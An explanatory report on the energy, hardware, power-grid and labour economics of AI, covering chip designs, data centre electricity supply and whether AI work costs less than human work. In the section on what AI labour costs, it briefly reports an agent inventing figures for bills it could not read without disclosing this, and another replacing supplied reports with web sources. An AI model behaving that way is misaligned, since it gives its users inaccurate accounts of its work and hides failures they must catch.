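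NorthPole uses more energy per token than the 0.151 joules that Chung and colleagues measured on a B200 running a model four times as large. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since IBM's figure for NorthPole covers whole servers and the B200 figure covers only the chip. NorthPole also gives each user about 360 tokens a second, compared with 13 on the B200. Still, the result suggests that keeping memory on the chip improves speed more than it saves energy, at least compared with a fully busy GPU. NorthPole also needs 288 cards to run a model that would fit in a single GPU's memory.

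### Analogue in-memory computing

Analogue designs go a step further and let the memory do the multiplying. The chip has a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor, or some similar device, at every crossing. Each device stores one weight as a conductance *G*, meaning how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages *V* to the rows, and the current that flows out of column *j* is

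*I*ⱼ = *G*₁ⱼ*V*₁ + *G*₂ⱼ*V*₂ + …

The multiplications happen through Ohm's law and the additions happen where the wires join, all at once and without moving any weights. Cannell points out that the cerebellum has a similar layout in three dimensions.

The most striking efficiency figures for language models come from simulations. In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) present an analogue circuit for attention, the step in which an LLM compares each token with the earlier ones. The circuit stores the KV cache as electric charge and computes with it in place. They estimate that, for this step, it would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU and run up to 100 times faster. A model adapted to the circuit writes about as well as GPT-2, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and attention is only part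 of an LLM's computation. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a large model running entirely on analogue hardware.

Noise is the main obstacle to analogue computing. By Cannell's formula, an analogue multiplication needs about 256 times as many charged particles at 8 bits as at 4, and he estimates that digital circuits become the better choice at around 8 bits. Stored conductances also drift, and devices differ slightly from one another. After each multiplication, the chip usually has to convert the currents back into digital numbers, which can use much of the energy saved. Cannell thinks the brain works this way, but he doubts that analogue chips will be worth the trouble with present manufacturing methods.

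### Models wired into silicon

If a chip will only ever run one model, its designers can build the weights into the circuit. The chip then doesn't have to fetch them from memory, and it needs none of the parts that make a processor programmable. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, cited earlier, proposes such a chip.

In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced the HC1, a chip with Meta's 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 8B built into it. The company reports about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. If one card draws 200 to 250 watts, which is my rough estimate, it uses 0.012 to 0.015 joules per token. An H100 serving one person would use about 1.5 joules per token, roughly a hundred times as much, just to read a model of that size from memory.

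The HC1's advantage is far smaller against a busy GPU. If energy falls in proportion to the number of weights, a B200 serving 512 users would need about 0.04 joules per token for an 8-billion-weight model, around three times what the HC1 needs. Part of that difference comes from the HC1's very low precision, which somewhat reduces the quality of its answers.

The owner of a chip with Llama 3.1 built in can't replace that 2024 model with a newer one. One large chip holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need over a hundred chips, and those chips couldn't run anything else once a better model appeared. That may be acceptable in a product that needs one modest ability for years, but it suits the leading models poorly while developers replace them every few months.

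### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only approach here that could get below the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. After copying out its answer, it undoes its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the idea to work by Charles Bennett in 1973, and later theorists showed how such programs can use less memory by taking more time, or the reverse.

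The circuit must also recover the energy in its wires. A normal chip connects a wire abruptly to its power supply and loses ½*CV*² as heat. If the voltage rises slowly instead, over a time *t* much longer than the wire's natural charging time *RC* (its resistance times its capacitance), the loss is only about

E = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

Taking ten times as long to charge a circuit cuts the energy lost to a tenth. The chip can then draw most of the charge back out and reuse it.

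No one appears to have run a language model on reversible hardware, so there is no result to compare with the others. Frank, who has spent much of his career on reversible computing, wrote in the discussion with DaemonicSigil that it has its own overheads and needs much more work before it is practical. Cannell adds that a normal chip removes small errors whenever it erases a bit, while in a reversible chip they build up until the machine spends energy correcting them.

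Efficiency gains that slow chips down also face a commercial obstacle, because electricity costs much less than hardware. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a chip cost the same and used no energy but ran at half the speed, a company would save about $3,000 in electricity for each H100 it replaced, but would need two of the new chips to do the same work, adding $30,000 in hardware costs.

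## Electricity supply as a limit on AI deployment

Electricity is cheap compared with chips, but a company may still be unable to get its data centre connected to the grid. Power shortages have delayed some AI data centres and influenced where companies build them, though AI's total power use has continued to grow quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) if they ran at full power at once. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands.

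Actual use is lower. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing an annual figure by the hours in a year gives the average power.

| Data centres | 2025 | IEA projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 TWh (18 GW) | 465 TWh (53 GW) |
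| Other | 330 TWh (38 GW) | 480 TWh (55 GW) |
| All | 485 TWh (55 GW) | 945 TWh (108 GW) |

An average of 18 GW is consistent with a capacity of 30 GW because chips don't always run at full power and many arrived late in the year. AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but data centres cluster in a few places. Data centres of all kinds use over a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, so a region can run short of electricity even when the rest of the country has plenty.

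The largest AI data center site in November 2026 was the New Carlisle campus of Anthropic and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), or roughly 1,240 MW with cooling and other overhead. About four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The projects now under construction imply slower growth than the ten-month doubling of recent years. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times the present record after about 18 months, which is equivalent to doubling every 16 months.

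### Why forecasts differ

Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares three forecasts of data centre electricity use in the United States. All three put the 2024 total at around 180 TWh. For 2030, the IEA projects 426 TWh, while the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives a range of 383 to 793 TWh. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects 325 to 580 TWh by 2028.

The laboratory starts from equipment shipments, and the IEA extends that method to the world. EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects and assumes that only some of them will open. Mytton considers EPRI's method useful for planning grids but warns that an announcement is only a claim on future power. Developers won't build all 140 data centres proposed in Britain, which IET reports could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

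Simple extrapolation gives about ten times the IEA's 53 GW. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power that new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, 30 GW at the end of 2025 would become about 550 GW at the end of 2030, or 15% of the world's average electricity output in 2025. In 2025, Anthropic expected AI in the United States alone to need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028.

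The IEA's projection is low partly because it assumes that supply will limit demand. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the central projection remains close to the 2025 projection, despite the boom in spending, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

### From the power station to the chip

A transformer at the power station raises the voltage for long-distance lines. Near the data centre, a substation lowers it, and equipment inside the building lowers it further to the level the chips need. A shortage at any of these stages can leave finished chips without power. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips. According to TechSpot, Microsoft had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", buildings with power already connected.

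The worst delays come before construction. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes how an American grid operator connects a new power plant or large user. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant or user attached, finds the lines and transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer decides to go ahead, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes another price. The utility starts on the upgrades only after the two sides sign an agreement.

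Grid operators generally handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers file many that they don't expect to complete. Some ask to connect the same project in several places and keep only the cheapest option. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of projects later in the queue. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

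Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, pending requests to connect data centres to ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas, totalled 143.5 GW, while the highest demand ERCOT had ever met was 85.9 GW. The queue for power plants also holds data centres back, since they need the plants' output.

Gas turbines and transformers are scarce too, and the IEA reports that the number of proposed data centres is straining permitting authorities. Local opposition adds to the delay. 404 Media reports that people have begun to fight construction, partly because of higher energy costs. Some places have imposed moratoriums on data centres, and a Heatmap headline listed in the newsletter fasterplease mentions lawsuits challenging the moratoriums as unconstitutional.

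### Gas, batteries and cutting use at peak hours

The quickest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate power on site. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines, and Ostrovsky reports that it had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply.

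Few companies have repeated this at scale. The IEA used satellites to track American data centres that plan their own gas plants and found many still at an early stage. AI computing can raise or lower its power draw suddenly, which is difficult for gas plants to match. Grid power is also cheaper on average and more reliable, so most companies treat on-site gas as temporary.

The IEA considers on-site batteries critical for the next generation of AI data centres because they can absorb these swings. The best measured case of rapid battery construction is the Texas grid, ERCOT, which had almost no battery storage in 2020 and could draw 8.6 GW from batteries by October 2025, according to Works in Progress. But batteries run down after a few hours, so they can carry a data centre through a peak but can't replace a missing grid connection.

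Data centres could also use less power at peak hours. Operators build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, calculated that American grids could accept 76 GW of new data centres if these cut their annual use by 0.25%. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, a small loss compared with waiting several years for a connection.

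The 76 GW comes from a model, and real tests have been small. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power draw of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during peak demand. Ostrovsky points out that if cutting use on request were easy, data centres would already be doing it. Incentives are also a problem. Most American grids pay power plants for being available at peak times, and a plant that accepts a quick connection without guaranteed access at the peak loses those payments. Of the capacity in the queue, 87% has chosen to wait for full service.

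### Training across several sites

A company that can't get several gigawatts of power at one site can try to get a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. Serving users from many sites is easy because each request can go to any site with spare capacity. Training across them is harder because all the chips update the same weights and have to keep their copies synchronized.

The usual solution is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a large batch of text. It calculates how the weights should change, exchanges the result with the other sites, and applies the combined change before the next batch begins. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

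Epoch AI calculated whether the method could support a 10 GW training run, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Its plan places 23 data centres beside American gas plants with spare capacity and connects the centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. They would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. The centres would have to complete each data exchange within a quarter of a second to avoid lengthening the run by more than five days.

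Light travels the length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds. Sending the updates takes longer, because 72 trillion 16-bit numbers come to over 10¹⁵ bits. A link carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second would bring the total to about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit. The link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI prices the whole network at $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and about $150 billion for the servers.

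The batch size is the least certain number in the plan. Larger batches allow more time between exchanges, but beyond some size, increasing them further does little to improve the model. Epoch AI extrapolated the plan's batch size from smaller experiments, and it is about 17 times the largest that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A network of 23 sites would also need permits in many states and have more ways to fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can first. The calculation is still good evidence that the capacity of one power station or grid connection doesn't set the maximum size of a training run.

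### Electricity's share of the cost

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also said that power will limit every future data centre, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy.

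Ho, Edelman, You and Denain disagree in Epoch AI's newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025). They argue that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so AI companies can outbid other buyers and pay for expensive sources that nobody else would use.

Epoch AI's prices for the 10 GW plan give a rough cost for one gigawatt. The table assumes that servers last five years and buildings fifteen, and that the site runs at full power all year on electricity that costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

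| Item | Price | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $15 billion | $3.0 billion | 70% |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $9 billion | $0.6 billion | 14% |
| Electricity, 8.76 TWh | | $0.7 billion | 16% |
| Total | | $4.3 billion | 100% |

Electricity's true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out staff and the return investors expect on $24 billion, and real sites can cost more. Works in Progress puts OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt.

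If the price of electricity doubled, the total cost would rise by 16%, or about $58 million a month. Leaving the servers idle for a month would waste $250 million worth of their working life. A company could therefore pay double for four months to open one month sooner and still save money. The lost revenue may be even larger. LongPort, summarising an analysis by SemiAnalysis, says a 1 GW site could earn up to tens of billions of dollars a year. At $10 billion a year, one extra month of revenue would cover more than a year's electricity.

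These sums show that companies would be willing to pay for power, but they can buy only what is available. A developer at the back of a first-come, first-served queue can't buy a place at the front, which is why Works in Progress proposes auctioning places. Paying more for a turbine may move a company ahead of other buyers, but it doesn't produce another turbine until the manufacturer expands, so higher prices have more effect over five years than over one.

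### Delays and prices in 2026

Electricity became more expensive in 2026, though not by enough to deter AI companies. According to Ostrovsky, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. Even if the entire electricity bill in the table rose by 76%, the site's yearly cost would rise by 12%.

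Judging by price, memory chips became scarcer. Their price rose sixfold between May 2025 and May 2026, according to data cited by Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centres. But prices understate the shortage of electricity, because grid connections are allocated by queue rather than by price.

The record on delays is mixed. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be fully operational by September 2027. The date for the Wisconsin campus is now the second quarter of 2028, which would be a delay of seven to nine months if both forecasts describe the same project. Power supply is only one possible cause of any delay. Abilene, by contrast, grew from 0.3 GW in April 2026 to about 0.8 GW in November.

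A delay of this length at every site would reduce AI's power capacity but not cap it. If capacity grows 1.8-fold a year, opening every site eight months late leaves about a third less capacity at any given date. Capacity still grows at the same rate unless the delays keep getting longer.

So far, the evidence favors Epoch AI's view as a forecast of total AI deployment. Chip sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year into late 2026, and buyers would be unlikely to keep ordering at that rate if they expected to leave most of the chips unplugged. The opposing view better describes what individual developers face, since many of them can't get a grid connection when they want it at any price. Neither view has been tested against growth of hundreds of gigawatts. At that scale, AI companies would be bidding for a large part of the world's electricity, and the costs to other users could provoke political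 limits that companies couldn't avoid by paying more.

### Who gets access, and to which models

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a leading open model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Typical use | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
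|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General use | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Agents with long histories | 500 million |

The same chips, on similar power, produce one-fortieth as many tokens for an agent with a long history as in general use. At the 10 GW plan's allowance of 196 kilowatts per 72-chip server rack, one gigawatt would support about 2 billion output tokens a second in general use but around 50 million for these agents.

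Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is the weaker of the two because it relies on total token counts, which mix large and small models. If these trends continue, capacity for long agent sessions will run short first. Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise for those willing to pay, and everyday users to move to smaller models. These users may hardly notice, because small models are improving quickly enough to match today's best ones soon.

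Some AI companies have already begun rationing computing power. In April 2026 the newsletter FutureParty reported that OpenAI had dropped its video generator Sora to free computing power and that Anthropic was limiting customers' use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers see usage limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of the same shortage. The shortage is of working computers, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it comes from a lack of electricity or of chips.

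The largest developers can avoid the shortage for a time by taking capacity from others. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is quadrupling each year, growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that others still have much of the world's AI computing power. Once the leading developers have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Until then, smaller companies, universities and users who pay little or nothing feel the shortage most.

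Scarce power also changes where companies build data centers. Texas attracts them partly because ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading the lines, if the plants agree to cut their output when the lines are full. Other grid operators make most plants wait for the upgrades.

### The United States, China and the Gulf

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, but its electricity supply is under more strain than China's. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States held about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China held about 15%, though many systems serve users in other countries. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* cites projections by the research firm BNEF that data centres will account for 38% of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024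 and 2030, compared with 6% in China.

China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an opinion article in the Delaware Valley Journal. The difference in usable power is smaller, because 83% of the new Chinese capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* reports that Chinese data centres can pay less than half the American price for electricity and can go from planning to operation in months. The Chinese government also steers energy-intensive data centres towards western regions with surplus wind and solar power.

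After touring Chinese AI companies in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there took the availability of energy for granted (Fortune, 2025). Ma argues that American companies have efficient chips but too little power to run them, while Chinese companies have enough power but rely on less efficient domestic chips.

Cheap electricity makes up for only a little of this. Halving the electricity price in the one-gigawatt example would cut the yearly cost by 8%, and a chip that did half as much work per joule would cancel the saving. China can run inefficient chips in large numbers, but so far it seems unable to make enough of them. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Plentiful power would become a much larger advantage if China could produce or import enough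 good chips.

The Gulf states offer sites, energy and money to companies that already have access to American chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a 1 GW data centre for OpenAI. Epoch AI's data lists it as part of a planned 5 GW campus that G42 will operate with several American companies. At full size, the campus would exceed any single site now planned in the United States for 2028, but war has made the region riskier to build in. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing worldwide, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI.

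## Energy and the replacement of human labour

On benchmark tasks, an AI agent uses roughly 70 to 210 Wh of electricity, costing less than two cents, for each hour of expert work it saves. Chips cost far more, and the time people spend checking the AI's work costs even more, so the cost of electricity has almost no influence today on whether an employer replaces a worker. Electricity would matter much more to wages if chips became so plentiful that AI and people mainly competed for energy.

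### Energy per hour of work saved

In the GDPval test of GLM 5.2 described earlier, Zeinali and colleagues also counted the time each attempt saved. If the AI's work was at least as good as the expert's, they took the expert's recorded time and subtracted the AI's running time. If it was worse, they counted no saving. The average was 1.64 hours per attempt, for 119 Wh of server energy:

119 Wh / 1.64 hours ≈ 73 Wh per hour saved

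This figure is between the 20 Wh an expert's brain uses in an hour and the 100 Wh the whole body uses. It already includes the energy used in failed attempts.

The energy used per hour saved rises to 207 Wh when the comparison is with experts who use AI themselves. On tasks where at least one of four AI runs matched the assisted expert, full automation saved 1.24 hours compared with an unaided expert. Giving the expert an AI assistant would have saved 0.43 of those hours.

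The energy per hour saved also varies between occupations. These figures compare GLM 5.2 with unaided experts.

| Occupation group | Energy per hour saved |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 35 Wh |
| Software development | 38 Wh |
| Management | 41 Wh |
| Sales | 138 Wh |
| Office and administrative support | 151 Wh |
| Healthcare | 166 Wh |
| Law | 185 Wh |

Law comes last because its tasks were short. GLM 5.2 succeeded on 60% of them, but each of those had taken the lawyers only 1.3 hours, so it could save little time. The choice of model matters about as much as the type of work. Gemma 4 31B used about 26 Wh per hour saved, although it saved only two-thirds as much time per task as GLM 5.2.

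Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini (2025), in *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights*, report that AI cut the energy used to process invoices and similar documents by 70–90%. But they assumed that the AI used 0.5 Wh per document, based on Google's figure for a median prompt. Two of the three researchers also work for the company that developed the system.

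### Hours of labour per gigawatt

At 73 Wh per hour saved, a gigawatt of server power would save about 14 million hours of expert work every hour. Over a year, that equals the working time of 60 million people at 2,000 hours each. At 207 Wh, it would save about 5 million hours every hour, or the annual working time of 21 million people.

These numbers are upper bounds because they leave out idle machines and cooling, which add about 20% by Google's proportions, and the time people need to check the results. In the original GDPval study, checking took experts 27% as long as doing the work. At that rate, checking a task that GLM 5.2 completed successfully would take around 0.86 hours, since those tasks averaged about 3.2 hours.

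| Hours saved per hour by one gigawatt | Unaided experts | Experts who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Server energy only | 13.8 million | 4.8 million |
| With idle machines and cooling | 11.5 million | 4.0 million |
| With a 0.86-hour check of every attempt | 5.4 million | None |

The last cell is empty because GLM 5.2 saves only 0.58 hours per attempt compared with an expert who uses AI, which is less time than the check takes. A quicker check would leave some saving. The result depends far more on how long people spend checking than on the servers' electricity use.

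Two estimates that don't use GDPval also come out lower. The blog post *Compute as People* uses token counts and prices to estimate that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At 1,200 watts per chip, including its share of the data centre's other power use, a gigawatt would run enough chips to do about 1.7 million hours of expert work every hour. The true number may be higher, because prices include profit, which makes the AI appear to need more chip time than it does.

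In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 7 million "digital workers", by dividing the tokens its models process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. If these workers have eight-hour days and OpenAI was using about 0.75 gigawatts to serve its users, each gigawatt powered the equivalent of about 3 million hours of work every hour. Token counts don't measure whether any of that work was useful.

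A global calculation shows how loose the GDPval bound is. *Compute as People* puts the number of knowledge workers at about a billion. If each works 2,000 hours a year, replacing all that work at 73 Wh an hour would take about 146 TWh. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so by this measure they already had enough electricity to do all the world's knowledge work. They didn't do it because much of their electricity went to training and to requests that replaced nobody's work, and because most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks with complete instructions.

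Many jobs are also unsuitable for AI agents. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) searched a US government database of 923 occupations for computer tasks that agents might do. It found 2,131 such tasks, out of 18,796 in total, in 287 occupations. These figures count task descriptions, so they don't measure the share of working hours agents could take over.

### What AI labour costs

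Zeinali and colleagues put the cost of one GLM 5.2 attempt at $1.92, mostly for renting a server with eight H200 chips from Amazon. That is $1.17 per hour saved, compared with median wages that averaged about $40 an hour for the experts it replaced. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an attempt costs about one cent, or 0.6% of the rental price. This is well below electricity's 16% share of a data centre's own costs, because on-demand rental prices also cover the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents the server.

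The price of a task hardly follows its energy use. GPT-OSS 120B cost slightly more per task than GLM 5.2 but used 68% less energy. An average attempt by GLM 5.2 would cost about a dollar more at Google's rental price than at the lower price from CoreWeave, another cloud company. That difference is roughly a hundred times the cost of the attempt's electricity.

A shortage of power could still make AI labour expensive. *Position* (2026), a paper on the economics of running LLMs, writes a data centre's output as

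tokens per second = min(computing speed / FLOP per token, power / energy per token) × utilisation

Only the smaller of the two ratios matters. A site that runs short of power leaves some of its chips idle, and customers then pay more to rent the chips that are running, even if the price of electricity stays the same.

Wang and colleagues hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as analysing data or designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88% less time.

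But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower, and some of their failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another struggled with the company reports it had been given and searched the web for replacements. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones fail less often, but an employer comparing $2.39 with $24.79 still has to account for the failures.

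The earlier formula for trying the AI once, checking the result and redoing failures by hand also works for money. The AI route is cheaper if

*w* > (cost of AI + cost of checking) / cost of a person

where *w* is the agent's success rate. If checking costs 27% as much as doing the task, the Claude agent has to succeed more than 37% of the time. Without any checking, 10% would be enough, provided that failures were obvious.

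An expert paid $40 an hour costs about $128 for a 3.2-hour task. Using GLM 5.2 instead costs $1.92 for the attempt, about $35 to check the result and, because 42% of attempts fail, an average of $54 to redo the work. The total is about $90, or 30% less than the expert. People's time makes up 98% of that total and electricity about 0.01%. Making AI more reliable would therefore save employers far more than making it more energy-efficient.

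Whether AI is worth its price can also depend on its reliability. Zeinali and colleagues compared their four runs per task with the work of experts who used AI. When they gave credit only for tasks on which at least three of the runs succeeded, the work was worth less than the $7.92 it cost to run the AI.

Some companies now spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Some heavy users run up bills of over $150,000 a month. These bills are a poor guide to what useful work costs, because some employees compete to use the most tokens. Estrada (2026), in the Fortune article *McKinsey*, reports that companies' AI bills are growing even though models are getting cheaper.

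The best models still can't replace an employee outright. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*).

### Physical work

Robots need energy to move things as well as to compute. Comparable measurements of robots and people doing the same job are scarce, but basic physics gives a rough estimate. Lifting a 20-kilogram box by one metre takes about 200 joules, so lifting 300 of them takes about 16 Wh. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into motion, so a worker would burn about 65 Wh on top of the body's resting needs. An electric motor at 80% efficiency would use 20 Wh.

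A robot can easily lose that advantage because it also has to move its own arms, keep its balance and process camera images. A single H100 running at full power to control it would use 700 Wh in an hour, far more than the lifting requires. A fixed factory arm that repeats one movement needs little computing, so its energy use probably compares better with a person's than a general-purpose robot's does. As with office work, electricity is cheap enough that the machine's price and upkeep are likely to matter more.

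### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI could do every job better and more cheaply, as long as computing power is scarce. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by concentrating on whatever they do best relative to their other options, even if someone else does everything better.

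In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to work as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so using it for medicine gives up $1,000. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave the medical work to the human doctor.

This protects the doctor's job but not their pay. If chips become plentiful enough that the same computing power costs only $300, there will be enough AI for both jobs, and competition will bring the price of an AI appointment down to $300. An appointment with the human doctor provides a fifth as much value, so the doctor can charge only $60.

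Smith replies that computing power won't become cheap in this way, because the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's best uses. So far, though, the price of AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, despite soaring demand. Wages depend on that price because it determines what an employer would pay for a machine to do the same work.

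The economist Pascual Restrepo makes the link between wages and computing explicit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

where *L* is the work done by people, *Q* the computing power used for that work, and *α* the amount needed to match one unit of human work. A person who does one unit saves *α* units of computing power for use elsewhere. In a competitive market, the wage for work that AI also does is therefore

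wage = *α* × value of one unit of computing power

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts or literature, is valuable but not essential to growth. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if it pays less than it would cost to automate.

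Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people essential jobs. If AI and people shared the bottleneck work, AI's output would grow with the supply of chips, but human output would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. Comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise, and when one side is much larger, it produces every good and sets the prices.

In this model, wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AI, but nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, though this may take a long time. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the world's computers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, eight billion human brains would have 8,000 times as much computing power. The estimate for computers dates from 2023 and is already too low, but human brains would still have far more in total. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's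 Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, doubt that Restrepo's long-run results are very informative about the next century.

Smith and Restrepo agree that scarce computing power supports wages, so the main disagreement is about how long it will stay scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated in October 2026, based on the supply of memory chips, that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. There are about a billion knowledge workers, so computing power could remain scarce for work that needs the best models while becoming plentiful for other work.

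### When people and AI compete for energy

Smith's argument has an important exception, which appears at the start of the 2026 repost of his article. A shortage of computing power limits only AI, but people need energy too. If chips were so easy to make that energy was the only limit on AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to what happened to horses, which lost their place in cities partly because their stables took up valuable land.

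The outcome for human labour depends on what is scarce. Suppose AI does an hour of work as well as a person and uses 0.1 kWh, close to GLM 5.2's 73 Wh plus cooling. An employer will then pay a person no more for that hour than the cost of the chips and electricity.

| What is scarce | Chips, per hour of work | Electricity, per kWh | Highest wage | Electricity that eight hours' pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
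| Chips, because others would pay $40 for them | $40 | $0.08 | $40.01 | 4,000 kWh |
| Chips, at roughly today's rental prices | $1.20 | $0.08 | $1.21 | 121 kWh |
| Energy, with cheap chips | $0.02 | $1 | $0.12 | 0.96 kWh |
| Energy only, with free chips | $0 | Any price | A tenth of that price | 0.8 kWh |

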